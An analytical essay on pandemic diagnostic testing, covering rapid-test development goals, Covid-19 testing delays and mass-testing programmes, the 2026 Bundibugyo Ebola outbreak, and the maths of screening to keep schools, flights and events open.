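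The one-minute goal looks harder than the ten-day one. Running forty cycles of PCR in a minute would leave 1.5 seconds for each cycle of heating and cooling, and no time to prepare the sample. Liquid takes several minutes to travel along an ordinary test strip. IFP lists breath sensors, faster PCR and synthetic replacements for antibodies among the technologies worth funding, and thinks it is too early to pick one. After interviewing more than 20 experts, it concluded that tests meeting the framework were possible within two to five years of late 2024. That period has not ended, but no test on the market gives a one-minute result for a pathogen that was unknown ten days earlier.

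The official American targets are slower. The national biodefence strategy's target is 90 days from the identification of a biological incident. BARDA's is 45 days from the declaration of a public health emergency, which can come weeks after the incident is identified.

IFP considers even 45 days too slow. The WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and 45 days later New York City shut its public schools. BARDA's target of a hundred million tests would be enough for fewer than a third of Americans to test once. The tests would be much more useful as a first delivery for hospitals, care homes and the worst-affected cities.

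IFP sees a use for slower tests in the meantime. It endorses a proposal to get the first authorised PCR test to public health laboratories within 48 hours of officials identifying a possible biological incident. South Korea's early testing relied on hundreds of high-capacity PCR sites and used no home tests.

### Where the months went in 2020

IFP says the first over-the-counter Covid-19 test took eight months, but it counts to 17 November 2020, its date for the first home test. That test, made by Lucira and based on LAMP, required a prescription. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first home test that Americans could buy without a prescription, an antigen test from the Australian company Ellume, on 15 December, a week after the first dose of vaccine outside a trial.

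| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| WHO publishes a German laboratory's PCR design | 13 January | 2 |
| FDA authorises the CDC's laboratory test | 4 February | 24 |
| FDA authorises the first cartridge PCR test for use near patients | 20 March | 69 |
| FDA authorises the first antigen test, for clinics | 8 May | 118 |
| FDA authorises the first home test, by prescription | 17 November | 311 |
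| FDA authorises the first home test without a prescription | 15 December | 339 |

The early American delay in PCR testing came from faulty kits and restrictive rules. The CDC's kits had a design flaw and were probably contaminated, and the FDA did not relax its rules for tests from academic laboratories and private companies until 29 February. Because tests were scarce, the CDC restricted who could have one. The first American in hospital with Covid-19 from an unknown source did not meet the criteria at first, and doctors waited four days for a diagnosis.

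Making antibodies probably took up part of the wait until May for an antigen test. This step may now be getting shorter. The progress in AI protein design that Kaelber describes suggests that developers could soon design the two binders a strip needs from a protein's predicted shape, without immunising animals. They would still have to check that the binders survive on a dry strip and don't react to common cold viruses.

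Another seven months passed between the first antigen test for clinics and the first for home use without a prescription, a delay that antibodies cannot explain. Developers had to make tests that untrained people could use, and then prove that those people used them correctly. IFP mostly blames the FDA, which held home tests to the standards for clinical diagnosis. IFP considers some of the FDA's requirements practically unattainable for home tests. It proposes letting developers start selling tests once they have good laboratory evidence, and having the FDA withdraw those that perform badly in use.

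Under the proposal, a bad test could do harm before anyone withdraws it. But IFP cites modelling in which nationwide antigen testing from June to December 2020 would have saved more than 100,000 American lives and raised GDP by at least $395 billion. Even if the true benefit were a tenth of that, several months of extra caution would have meant many avoidable deaths and billions of dollars in lost output.

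Manufacturing and purchasing also caused delays. Swabs ran short, and the government placed its large orders late and often only for the short term. Nobody can stockpile a test for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, so IFP suggests storing swabs, strip material and half-finished kits that manufacturers could adapt within days.

Parts of the American system for developing new tests are still operating. BARDA was paying for Bundibugyo vaccine development in 2026, and the Pentagon has a diagnostics programme that covers several haemorrhagic fevers. RADx was an emergency programme that IFP wanted Congress to fund permanently. The government stopped posting free Covid-19 tests to households in March 2025. That month, a federal court struck down an FDA rule that would have tightened control over tests that laboratories develop in-house. IFP had reported that hospital and public health laboratories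 warned such controls could slow them down in an emergency.

### The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak

For test developers, the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 was easier to respond to than a new virus would have been. It was caused by Bundibugyo virus, which scientists had known about since an outbreak in Uganda in 2007. They had its genome, and some laboratory kits could already detect it.

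The first known patient was a health worker in Mongbwalu, a town in the eastern province of Ituri, who fell ill in late April, on the 24th according to the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Local staff tested the first samples with GeneXpert, the standard machine for Ebola testing in much of Africa, and the result was negative. The provincial laboratory in Bunia then tested 20 samples from a nearby health zone, which were also negative.

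The machine was working correctly. Its Ebola cartridge detects Zaire ebolavirus, the species behind most recorded outbreaks, and Bundibugyo is a different species. Akande and colleagues think the negative results may have made doctors less likely to suspect Ebola and more likely to diagnose malaria or a similar illness.

According to the WHO's *EUL for IVDs* (2026), the agency received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness with high mortality in Ituri. Samples went to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, where scientists identified Bundibugyo virus by sequencing within 16 hours. This was on 14 May, nearly three weeks after the health worker fell ill. Models suggest that the virus had jumped from an animal two or three months before it was identified, so it may have spread for much longer than the known cases show.

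Besides the Burundi cluster, BEACON had flagged suspected haemorrhagic fevers in two Congolese provinces, including Kasaï, in early March and in South Sudan on 22 April. In Kasaï, a patient died, others fell ill and an Ebola PCR test was negative. Nobody has shown that any of these clusters was Bundibugyo. If one was, using the wrong cartridge delayed detection of the outbreak by months rather than weeks.

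### From identification to a usable test

Roche had a PCR test six days after scientists published the sequence. The test was for research use only (Alexander, *Roche develops PCR test to detect the Ebola Bundibugyo virus*). By 17 June the diagnostics non-profit FIND had counted 130 tests, finished or in development, whose makers said they could detect the virus.

Most of these tests were of little immediate help. The WHO, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) and their partners invited manufacturers to submit their products for independent evaluation. To qualify, a company had to be able to supply at least 2,000 test kits and five devices within 15 days. The table shows the results from IPPS's update on day 45 of the international emergency.

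| Kind of test | Counted by FIND | Eligible submissions | Chosen for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory PCR | 66 | 37 | About 20 |
| Cartridge and similar machines | 25 | 21 | 5 |
| Portable molecular tests | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Antigen strips | 27 | 22 | 11 |

Tests that need a laboratory were the most numerous, and there were fewest portable molecular tests that a village could use. IPPS attributes the lack of portable tests largely to the difficulty of processing blood samples outside a laboratory. Tests that use nasal swabs avoid that problem, so progress on portable tests for respiratory viruses may not carry over to Ebola.

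On 2 July, the WHO issued its first emergency listing, a temporary approval that helps countries and aid agencies decide what to buy. The listing was for a laboratory PCR kit from Shanghai ZJ Bio-Tech, which the WHO's announcement (2026) describes as a molecular test for blood samples. It came 49 days after the virus was identified and 37 days after the WHO invited applications.

The WHO then listed a laboratory kit from the German company altona Diagnostics on 29 July, according to its list of tests (2026). By 7 August it had also listed a test for RADIONE, a cartridge-style machine from the South Korean company KH Medical. The test gives a result in about 65 minutes, according to the WHO's *2 additional tests listed under the EUL for IVDs* (2026). On 3 September Cepheid (2026) announced a listing for a GeneXpert panel that covers Bundibugyo and other Ebola viruses, along with Marburg, Lassa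 and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. This let hospitals use the GeneXpert machines they already had, 112 days after the virus was identified.

For RADIONE, the limit was a shortage of machines rather than approval. Congolese health workers were using the test well before its listing, because the country already had some of the machines for mpox and Africa CDC had recommended suitable tests by 22 May. In an early comparison on 148 samples from suspected patients, its results agreed well with those of the altona laboratory kit. Africa CDC secured the manufacturer's entire production, and in early July IPPS still called the number of instruments in the field a main bottleneck.

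Cepheid's wider panel for the GeneXpert already had FDA clearance for use by the US Department of Defense when the company donated a first shipment in June. The test therefore worked on a machine that African hospitals already owned, but the cartridge had been developed for a different customer. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) attributes this to closed platforms, on which only the manufacturer can supply tests. MSF Access, which is part of Médecins Sans Frontières, wants machines that accept other developers' tests. Regulators would then have to decide who is responsible for a wrong result when one company makes the machine and another makes the test, and MSF Access admits that the WHO's approval system is not well suited to this.

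The Congolese response started with one laboratory able to detect the virus. It had ten testing sites by early July and eventually 19, which together ran more than 3,000 tests a day. But testing stayed in hospitals and laboratories. IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak the world moved fast* reported on 25 August, day 100 of the emergency, that there was still no true point-of-care test. Under the Triple Rapid Framework, 10,000 such tests would have been in use within ten days.

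### How much a better test could have changed

By 2 December the country had recorded 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). This is the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record.

Nuzzo and her co-authors conclude that the science existed but there was no system for using it. They argue that a cartridge for Bundibugyo alone would still miss the next unexpected species. They want panels for whole virus families in local clinics, stronger laboratories in each district and sequencing in regional centres. The panels would remain useful between outbreaks by diagnosing everyday fevers. Nuzzo and her co-authors acknowledge that their argument relies on selected sources. Some of those sources come from their own institutions.

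Their case is strongest on recognizing the pathogen. A cartridge in Bunia that covered the whole virus family could have identified an Ebola virus in about an hour. Cepheid later supplied a suitable panel, which shows that this was technically possible. Sequencing in Bunia would also have helped, since the work in Kinshasa took less than a day and most of the delay came before it. If the virus had been completely new, sequencing might have been the only method that worked.

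The number of cases that earlier recognition would have prevented is harder to estimate. *Closing Critical Gaps in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola Response* gives just over 1,000 confirmed cases on 24 June. By 31 August there were 6,186, which implies a doubling time of about 26 days. If the outbreak had always grown at that rate, starting the same response 19 days earlier would have reduced the number of cases on any later date by about 40%. The real reduction could have been much larger, because a few health workers can trace the contacts of 20 patients but not of 2,000. It could also have been smaller, because part of the recorded growth came from better testing.

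The outbreak kept growing after tests became available, and much of that growth was due to problems a faster test would not have solved. In mid-November an earlier edition of the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Health workers were following up 79 to 84% of contacts each week, against a target of 95%. They lacked transport and phone coverage, and some communities were afraid of them or had fled their homes.

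The virus crossed into Uganda early, and Uganda also had no approved vaccine, treatment or point-of-care test for it. Yet it recorded only 20 confirmed cases, and the WHO declared its outbreak over on 25 August. Uganda had the advantage of knowing which virus to look for, and it faced far fewer cases. Still, its success suggests that laboratory tests can be good enough where health workers can safely reach patients and their contacts.

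A lack of money can cause both kinds of failure, so funding is less of a rival explanation. Akande and colleagues report that global spending on research and development for Ebola tests was only $8.3 million in 2023, all of it from American agencies. International health aid fell by 21% in 2025, mainly because of American cuts. Such cuts can leave a district without suitable cartridges or the staff to investigate an unexplained death. MSF Access adds that donors tend to pay for new products more readily than for electricity, sample transport and trained technicians.

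The location of deaths is probably the best evidence that a simpler test would still help. Of the 720 deaths that the WHO counted in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres. Many of these patients never reached a place with a PCR machine. An antigen strip that gave a result in 30 minutes could show a visiting health worker which patients to isolate, although it would miss some early infections. MSF Access cautions that Ebola samples are too dangerous for the kind of home testing used for Covid-19. The health worker would still need full protective equipment, a safe road to the village and a bed to send the patient to.

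## What mass testing achieved during Covid-19

Several governments tried to cut Covid-19 infections across a whole city or country by testing people who felt well. None chose the cities to test at random, although that would have been the cleanest way to measure the effect. They usually started when infections were rising, so the testing coincided with lockdowns, school closures and quarantine. To work out what testing added, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, which is much easier for some programmes than others.

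### Slovakia's national test

Slovakia, a country of 5.5 million people, began mass testing with a pilot in its four worst-affected counties on 23–25 October 2020. In a national round the following weekend, medical staff offered an antigen test to everyone aged 10 to 65 and to older people who were still working. A week later they returned to the 45 counties where at least 0.7% of tests had been positive. The national round required about 20,000 health workers and 40,000 soldiers and volunteers. Of the 5.3 million tests done over the three weekends, 50,466 were positive.

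Testing was voluntary, but anyone who declined had to stay at home for ten days. Employees needed a certificate showing a negative result to go to work, and people caught in public without one risked a fine of up to €1,659, about one and a half times the average monthly wage. About 83% of eligible people took part in the national round. Those who tested positive had to quarantine for ten days, as did their households and anyone they had recently met.

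Pavelka, Van-Zandvoort and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing*, compared the share of positive tests in the same counties from one weekend to the next. After adjusting for turnout and other differences, they estimated that each round cut infections by 56% (uncertainty range 52–59%). Infections outside the pilot counties had been growing by 4.4% a day, and compared with the level that growth would have produced, the fall was about 70%.

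This comparison includes no untested counties, and Slovakia had been tightening restrictions for weeks. The government shut secondary schools on 12 October and indoor restaurants on 15 October, banned non-essential movement on 24 October, and closed primary schools to older pupils on 26 October. Pavelka and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of testing from that of these measures. They argue that testing must have caused much of the decline, because a month of lockdown in the UK that November cut infections by only 30%. Slovak hospital admissions also appeared to fall sharply from mid-November.

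A simulation of the epidemic in one pilot county reproduced the observed fall only when both restrictions and testing had a substantial effect. In the simulation, infections a week after the first test were 70% lower if whole households quarantined, but only 22% lower if they did not. Most of the benefit therefore depended on quarantining household members who had not tested positive.

The rules also confined people who skipped the test. *Calculating the number of undetected active SARS-CoV-2 infections* reports 38,359 positive results among the 3.6 million people tested in the national round. Roughly 700,000 eligible people took no test, about 18 times as many as tested positive. If most of them obeyed the rules, the campaign worked partly as a lockdown for people who weren't tested.

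A better comparison comes from the decision to retest only some districts. The government announced the 0.7% threshold after the national round, so nobody could have prepared for it. *The impact of repeated mass antigen testing for COVID-19* (Kahanec, Lafférs and Schmidpeter, 2021) compared 41 retested districts with 27 that fell below the threshold. National restrictions applied equally to both groups, so they should not explain a difference between them. The study used results from routine testing instead of the mass tests, which avoids a problem with the weekend-to-weekend comparison. People who tested positive in one round were in quarantine during the next, and their absence would have lowered the share of positive tests even if the campaign had prevented no infections.

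Two weeks after the second round, new infections in the retested districts were about 30% lower than expected from the comparison. The standard error implies a range of roughly 7 to 47%. (The paper also gives 36%, but this treats a logarithmic figure as a percentage.) The result was similar when the researchers kept only districts close to the threshold, which makes it less likely that the drop was simply badly affected districts returning to normal. By the third week, the effect had disappeared.

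The 30% is the combined effect of one extra round of testing and its quarantine rules, so it does not isolate the effect of the test either. But it does exclude the effect of the national lockdown, and I expect any estimate that does so to be smaller than 70%.

Slovakia lifted its lockdown on 15 November, and a larger wave began at the end of the month. By early April 2021 more than 10,000 Slovaks had died of Covid-19. Infections could have rebounded even if the testing worked. If two rounds cut infections by 81%, as Pavelka and colleagues estimate for most of the retested counties, and growth then resumed at 4.4% a day, infections would return to their old level in about 38 days. To keep infections down, Slovakia would have had to go on testing, but it had struggled to find enough medical staff for even a few weekends.

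False positives were less of a problem than critics of the campaign commonly feared. *On Pilot Massive COVID-19 Testing by Antigen Tests in Europe* warned that they could outnumber true positives where infections were rare. But in one district of Bratislava, only 81 of 63,857 people tested positive, so the specificity there was at least 99.87%, even if all 81 results were false. Pavelka and colleagues put it above 99.85% nationally. At exactly 99.85%, false positives would have made up about a quarter of the positive results in the last round.

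### Liverpool's open-access testing

Liverpool took a less coercive approach to mass testing and made it voluntary. From 6 November 2020, anyone without symptoms who lived or worked in the city could take a supervised antigen test, and soldiers helped run the sites for the first month. The original plan was to test 75% of residents within two weeks, but only 24% had taken a test by 3 December and 33% by 2 January. About a third of those people tested more than once.

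Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions*, built a synthetic control for Liverpool, which is a weighted average of thousands of neighbourhoods elsewhere in England. They chose the weights so that the average matched Liverpool on deprivation, age, chronic illness and other characteristics, as well as on weekly Covid-19 admissions before testing could have had an effect. They then compared later admissions in Liverpool with that average. Hospital admissions are a good measure here because they depend less than case counts do on how many people take tests.

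| Period | Adjustment for looser rules in Liverpool | Difference in admissions | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November to 3 December | None needed | 43% lower | 29 to 57% |
| 6 November to 2 January | None | 16% lower | 0 to 27% |
| 6 November to 2 January | Yes | 25% lower | 11 to 35% |

England was in a national lockdown for almost all of the first period, so Liverpool and the comparison areas faced the same restrictions. In December, Liverpool had looser rules than most places like it. Zhang and colleagues estimated from other data that the stricter rules cut admissions by 17%, and adjusted for this. Without the adjustment, the result for the longer period could plausibly be due to chance.

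The 43% figure looks too large to be the effect of isolating people who tested positive. Suppose that 24% of residents each took one test on a random day in the first four weeks, and that an infection is detectable for six days. Only about one infected person in 20 would have taken a test while the infection was detectable. Even if all of them isolated before infecting anybody, transmission would fall by 5% in each round of infection, or by 23% after five rounds. Repeat tests, contact tracing and people choosing to test after a risky contact would all increase the reduction, but probably not to 43%.

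Some of the remaining difference may come from the city's large communications campaign, which Zhang and colleagues say may have made people more careful whether or not they took a test. Liverpool had also entered the strictest tier of local restrictions in mid-October, before other parts of England. Matching on earlier admissions should remove some of the effect of those earlier restrictions, but perhaps not all.

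Admissions in Liverpool rose to match those in the comparison areas in January, when the rest of the country began community testing. This would be expected if testing had been helping, although December's looser rules could also explain it. The study is decent evidence that the programme as a whole reduced admissions, but weak evidence about how much the tests contributed.

People in deprived neighbourhoods and people from ethnic minorities were less likely to get tested, although transmission tended to be higher among these groups. A voluntary programme can therefore test many people and still miss much of the spread.

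### South Korea's early PCR testing

South Korea used far fewer tests than Slovakia and targeted them more carefully. According to IFP, it had carried out just over 5,000 tests per million people by 17 March 2020, or about 260,000 in total. Slovakia, with a tenth of the population, carried out about 14 times as many in a single weekend.

South Korea's first large outbreak spread through a church in Daegu. Officials obtained the church's membership lists and tested members with and without symptoms. They traced the contacts of each case through interviews, phone records and card payments, and ordered those contacts to quarantine for two weeks. Local governments delivered food to people in quarantine and paid their living expenses, and those who broke quarantine faced prosecution. Daily cases peaked at about 900 at the end of February and fell below 100 by mid-March.

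By the end of 2020, about 900 South Koreans had died of Covid-19, or 18 per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States. South Korea achieved this without a national stay-at-home order, though it delayed the school year and many people in Daegu stayed at home by choice. Masks, border quarantine and recent experience of MERS all contributed to the gap in deaths, so it can't be used to estimate the value of tests. There was also no comparison region with the same tracing and less testing. It may not even make sense to ask what testing achieved on its own in South Korea, because tracing could start only after a test found a case.

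The same country's later experience shows how much the variant matters. After Omicron arrived, it recorded more than 600,000 cases in a single day in March 2022. By then most adults had been vaccinated, and the government had chosen to end routine contact tracing because it could no longer keep pace with cases.

### China before and after Omicron

Chinese cities tested everyone, often several times within a couple of weeks. They could do so because laboratories pooled samples. Laboratories usually mixed swabs from up to ten people in one tube and retested those people individually only if the pool was positive. Pooling saves the most tests when infections are rare. If one person in 1,000 is infected, testing a million people in pools of ten takes about 110,000 laboratory tests, including retests. If one in 20 is infected, about 40% of pools are positive and the total rises to around 500,000.

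Wuhan tested nearly ten million residents in May 2020 and found 300 infected people, none of whom had symptoms. A 76-day lockdown had already ended the epidemic there, so the campaign mainly confirmed that it was safe to reopen. In October 2020, Qingdao tested about 11 million people in five days after a dozen cases linked to a hospital, and found no wider spread. In mid-2021, Guangzhou combined repeated rounds of testing with local lockdowns and ended an outbreak of the more contagious Delta variant after about 150 infections.

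These cities kept infections very low for two years, but they always combined mass testing with contact tracing, moving infected people into hospitals or quarantine centres, and confining neighbourhoods. There is therefore no comparison group to show what testing achieved alone. In Qingdao, contact tracing might have contained the cluster without mass testing.

Shanghai is more informative because mass testing combined with lockdowns struggled to control infections there. In March 2022, the city of about 25 million tried to contain Omicron with targeted rounds of testing and short local closures, but infections kept rising. Officials locked down the eastern half on 28 March and the rest on 1 April, and tested residents repeatedly. New infections still climbed to about 27,000 a day in mid-April, and the general lockdown lasted until 1 June. The city recorded more than 600,000 infections.

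It is hard to know how much each measure contributed when several are used together and succeed. But if testing and a strict lockdown together took two months to control an outbreak, testing alone would clearly have failed. Control took that long partly because pooling samples becomes less efficient just as laboratories get busy, which delays results. People also kept infecting others in their households, and some may have caught the virus while queuing for tests.

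Large Chinese cities later required a negative PCR result every few days for entry to public places. Even so, the country was reporting about 40,000 infections a day by late November 2022. The government abandoned routine mass testing in December.

### England's Test and Trace

England's programme began in May 2020 and at first tested mainly people with symptoms. Garden Court North Chambers' *Module 7 hears asymptomatic spread of Covid not taken seriously enough* (2025) gives the budget for the UK's programmes as £37 billion. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that Test and Trace spent £13.5 billion in its first full financial year, well below its allocation.

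The auditors were unimpressed by the results of this spending. Surveys they cited in December 2020 suggested that between 10% and 59% of contacts fully complied with instructions to isolate. By May 2021 the programme had distributed 691 million rapid tests, but people had registered results for only 14% of them. People may have used many of the others without reporting the result, so nobody could tell what those tests had achieved.

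The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee said in March 2021 that there was no clear evidence that England's Test and Trace programme was effective overall. The government had justified the cost partly as a way to avoid another lockdown, but England had since gone through two more. In October 2021 the committee concluded that the programme had failed in its main objective of breaking chains of transmission so that people could return to a more normal life.

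The programme did not prevent two more lockdowns, but it may still have reduced transmission. Government modellers estimated that testing, tracing and isolation cut transmission by 18 to 33% in October 2020. R was then about 1.3, so it would have been 1.6 to 1.9 without them. The estimate includes the effect of people staying at home because they felt ill, which some would have done anyway.

A spreadsheet error provided better evidence about tracing. In late September and early October 2020, 15,841 positive results failed to reach contact tracers on time, although the infected people received their results as usual. Some areas had many more delayed cases than others, for reasons unrelated to how fast the virus was spreading. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared these areas and linked the error to at least 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths.

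That is about eight infections for every delayed case. The ratio is plausible despite the service's poor reputation, because with an R of 1.3 and five days between infections, one extra infection grows into about 30 over six weeks. Tracers would have had to prevent only one infection for every four cases to produce that ratio. This evidence persuades me that tracing did more than the parliamentary criticism suggests, although it does not show that the programme was worth its price.

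The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (19 November 2026) says, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, that the UK had a reliable test in January 2020 but had to halt most community testing by March because it had too little coordinated laboratory capacity. That month the UK could process fewer than 2,000 samples a day, while Germany's network of about 300 laboratories could process some 23,000. The Inquiry also found that people asked to isolate got too little financial and practical support, and it made nine recommendations, including a single UK-wide system.

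Public health directors welcomed the single system but want local government to help design it. They say poor access to real-time data made it very hard to monitor the effect of measures locally (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*). This is a large part of why the programme's value is still in dispute, as England spent billions of pounds on tests without setting up a way to find out whether they worked.

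### The $395 billion estimate

The case for mass testing in the United States rests more on models than on experience. In the best-known estimate, which IFP cites, national antigen testing from June to December 2020 could have saved more than 100,000 lives and raised GDP by at least $395 billion. The estimate depends on assumptions about uptake and isolation that IFP does not state.

Kahanec and colleagues describe a model by Atkeson and co-authors that simulates how Americans change their behaviour as infections rise and fall. In that model, the cheapest effective plan is to give everyone a rapid test, then give those who test positive a more specific rapid test. Whether the plan is worth its cost depends heavily on how many people obey quarantine and whether a negative result leads people to take more risks.

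About 240,000 Americans died of Covid-19 from June to December 2020, so saving the claimed 100,000 lives would have meant preventing about 40% of deaths. In Liverpool, where a third of residents were tested at least once, the adjusted estimate was a 25% fall in hospital admissions over eight weeks. A national programme with much more frequent testing might have done better, but cutting deaths by 40% over seven months would have required Americans to keep testing and isolating long after the novelty wore off.

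The economic case is more robust, because the programme would cover its cost even if it achieved only a quarter of the estimated gain in GDP. Testing 330 million people every week for 30 weeks takes 9.9 billion tests, which would cost about $50 billion at $5 each.

Supply is the bigger difficulty. The programme would have used more tests in seven months than RADx-backed companies delivered in two years. In June 2020 the first antigen test had been authorised only weeks earlier, and no American government could have bought 300 million tests a week. The estimate is best understood as the value of having a test and the factories ready in advance, rather than the loss caused by one bad decision that summer.

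A little direct evidence comes from the United States. Kahanec and colleagues report that a study by Callaway and Li compared Tennessee, which opened testing to everyone, with counties in neighbouring states. Easier access reduced infections in counties where cases were growing fast. It also reduced trips to work, so some of the benefit may have come from people staying at home.

### What separated success from failure

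| Programme | Time to result | Who took tests, and how often | Isolation | Main variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, early 2020 | About a day | Suspected cases, contacts and high-risk groups | Enforced, with food and money | Original |
| Slovakia, late 2020 | 15–30 minutes | Most adults, once to three times depending on the county | Whole households, with fines | Original |
| Liverpool, late 2020 | Under an hour | A third of residents, most of them once | Ten days for positives | Original, then Alpha |
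| Chinese cities, 2020–21 | About a day | Everyone, often several times | Quarantine centres and local lockdowns | Original, then Delta |
| Shanghai, 2022 | A day or more | Everyone, repeatedly | Quarantine centres and citywide lockdown | Omicron |
| England, 2020–21 | About 30 hours, plus delivery of home kits | People with symptoms, later everyone | Weakly supported | Original, then Alpha |

Slovakia and Liverpool had the fastest tests but got only a temporary benefit, while South Korea did better with slower ones. South Korea had tests and tracers working when there were still few cases to find. If a team of tracers can follow 100 cases a day and infections double every four days, a country with ten new cases a day has about 13 days before the team falls behind. A country that starts at 1,000 a day already has ten times as many cases as the team can follow.

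Repetition explains much of the difference between Slovakia and the Chinese cities. The two Slovak estimates imply that a country needs very different amounts of it. At 4.4% growth a day, infections rise by about 36% in a week. If each round of testing cuts infections by 30%, as Kahanec and colleagues found, weekly rounds would hold them roughly steady. If each round cuts them by 70%, infections would fall by more than half every week. In the imagined city, where infections double every four days, they rise more than threefold in a week. Weekly rounds with a 70% cut would only hold them level there, and with a 30% cut infections would still more than double each week.

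The higher figure combines the effect of testing with the effects of everything else that happened in Slovakia that autumn, including the lockdown. A government facing a fast-spreading new virus should therefore not expect weekly mass testing to replace other restrictions.

Support for isolation is the cheapest thing to improve. Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026) describes research by Richard Machin, an expert witness to the Inquiry, who identifies financial hardship as a significant barrier to isolating. UK statutory sick pay was about £96 a week in 2020. The government added a £500 payment for people on low incomes who had to isolate, but only from late September, and many people did not qualify.

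Paying £500 to each of the roughly 15,800 people in England whose results were omitted in the spreadsheet error, and to four contacts of each, would have cost about £40 million, or 0.3% of what Test and Trace spent that year. Money would not have persuaded everyone to comply, and Slovakia relied on fines instead. But carriers who can't afford to miss work may sensibly decide not to get tested, and a better test would not change that.

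How much mass testing could achieve depended on how easily the variant spread. By 2022, South Korea and China had some of the world's most practised testing systems, but neither could contain Omicron with them. Their earlier successes were against variants that infected fewer people per case and left more time to find each contact. A prepared country would have a fair chance of repeating South Korea's early success against a new pandemic virus with an R0 near that of the original Covid-19 virus. If the new virus spread like Omicron in a population without immunity, mass testing might slow the outbreak, but a government would need other ways to stop it.

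## Keeping workplaces, schools and travel open with tests

A city that cannot bring R below 1 can still use tests to keep some places open. How safe those places must be depends on what "open" means, and people use the word for at least three situations.

### Three meanings of "open"

The least ambitious way to keep workplaces open is to run only essential services while most people stay at home. Esvelt treats food, water, energy and law enforcement as the bare minimum, and estimates that their workers make up 4.6% of the US population. Adding health care and critical manufacturing raises the share to just over 10%, and including all occupations defined as essential raises it to 16.5%. As a group, these workers need relatively few tests, but each needs a high level of safety, because a government would fall back on essential services only in a very dangerous pandemic, and workers who think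 their job may kill them will stop turning up.

A more ambitious use of testing is to let a factory or school operate while the outbreak outside grows, by screening people before they enter. This can work if few infectious people get in and those who do infect few others.

At its most ambitious, keeping places open with tests means that everyone lives normally except people who test positive. Nobody then controls who meets whom, so either testing has to hold R below 1 across the whole city or the disease has to be mild enough for people to tolerate its spread. No country has clearly held R below 1 with tests alone.

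### The chance that someone gets in

Suppose *n* people arrive at a site, a share *q* of them is infectious, and the test finds a share *s* of the infectious ones. Each arrival then has a probability of *q*(1 − *s*) of being infectious and getting past the test. If the arrivals are independent of one another, the chance that at least one infectious person gets in is

1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *s*))ⁿ

If each of 1,000 people arriving at an event has a 0.5% chance of being infectious, the chance that at least one infectious person gets in is about 99%. Screening everyone with a test that detects 80% of infectious people lowers that chance to about 63%. The expected number of infectious people inside falls much more, from five to one.

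The table gives the chance of at least one infectious entrant without and with this test.

| Site | 0.05% infectious | 0.5% infectious | 5% infectious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of 30 | 1.5% → 0.3% | 14% → 3% | 79% → 26% |
| Flight with 200 passengers | 10% → 2% | 63% → 18% | Nearly 100% → 87% |
| Event with 1,000 people | 39% → 10% | 99% → 63% | Nearly 100% either way |

Whether it is acceptable to admit one infectious person depends on the disease. Suppose each infectious person at the event infects two others, so that screening cuts the expected number of infections from ten to two. If the disease kills one in 1,000 of the people it infects, organisers should expect one death for every 500 screened events, and many people would accept that risk. If it kills 30%, they should expect 0.6 deaths per screened event, not counting deaths among people the audience later infects. Hardly anyone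 would accept the second risk, even though the test reduces the danger by the same proportion in both cases.

For a highly lethal disease, the aim has to be to keep every infectious person out. To reduce the chance of a breach to 1%, the organisers would need a test that finds 99.8% of infectious people. With the 80% test, they could admit only ten people at the same risk.

Screening passengers protects the other people on a flight, but it does less for a country that wants to keep a virus out. If tests stop four in five infectious travellers, a fifth as many arrive, which delays the country's outbreak by about 2.3 doublings, or about nine days if cases double every four days. This is optimistic, because someone who caught the virus the day before flying will usually test negative. Once the virus is spreading locally, border tests gain even less time.

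Queues are a practical problem. If 1,000 people arrive over an hour and each waits 15 minutes for a result, about 250 people are waiting at any moment, and some may infect others in the queue. The one-minute test that IFP wants would cut the number waiting to about 17.

### Schools and universities

In spring 2021, English pupils who had been in close contact with an infected classmate had to stay at home for ten days. In *Daily testing for contacts of individuals with SARS-CoV-2 infection*, Young, Eyre and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 201 secondary schools and colleges either to keep this rule or to offer contacts daily antigen tests and let them attend on days when they tested negative. Contacts who chose the tests still had to isolate outside school.

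The weekly rate of symptomatic infection was 59.1 per 100,000 people in the schools that kept the rule and 61.8 in the schools that offered daily tests. After adjustment for local case rates and other differences, the rate in the testing schools was 0.96 times the rate in the others, with an uncertainty range of 0.75 to 1.22. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 50%, so daily testing met their standard even at the top of that range.

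The testing policy passed the trial even though its tests found only 53% of the infections that PCR found. This was possible because few contacts were infected. Out of every 100 contacts, about two had the virus and the tests caught one of them, while quarantine kept about 98 uninfected people at home. The trial is good evidence that tests can replace quarantine when few contacts are infected. It does not show how much tests reduce infections compared with doing nothing, because every school used either tests or quarantine for contacts, and both groups also offered everyone antigen tests twice a week.

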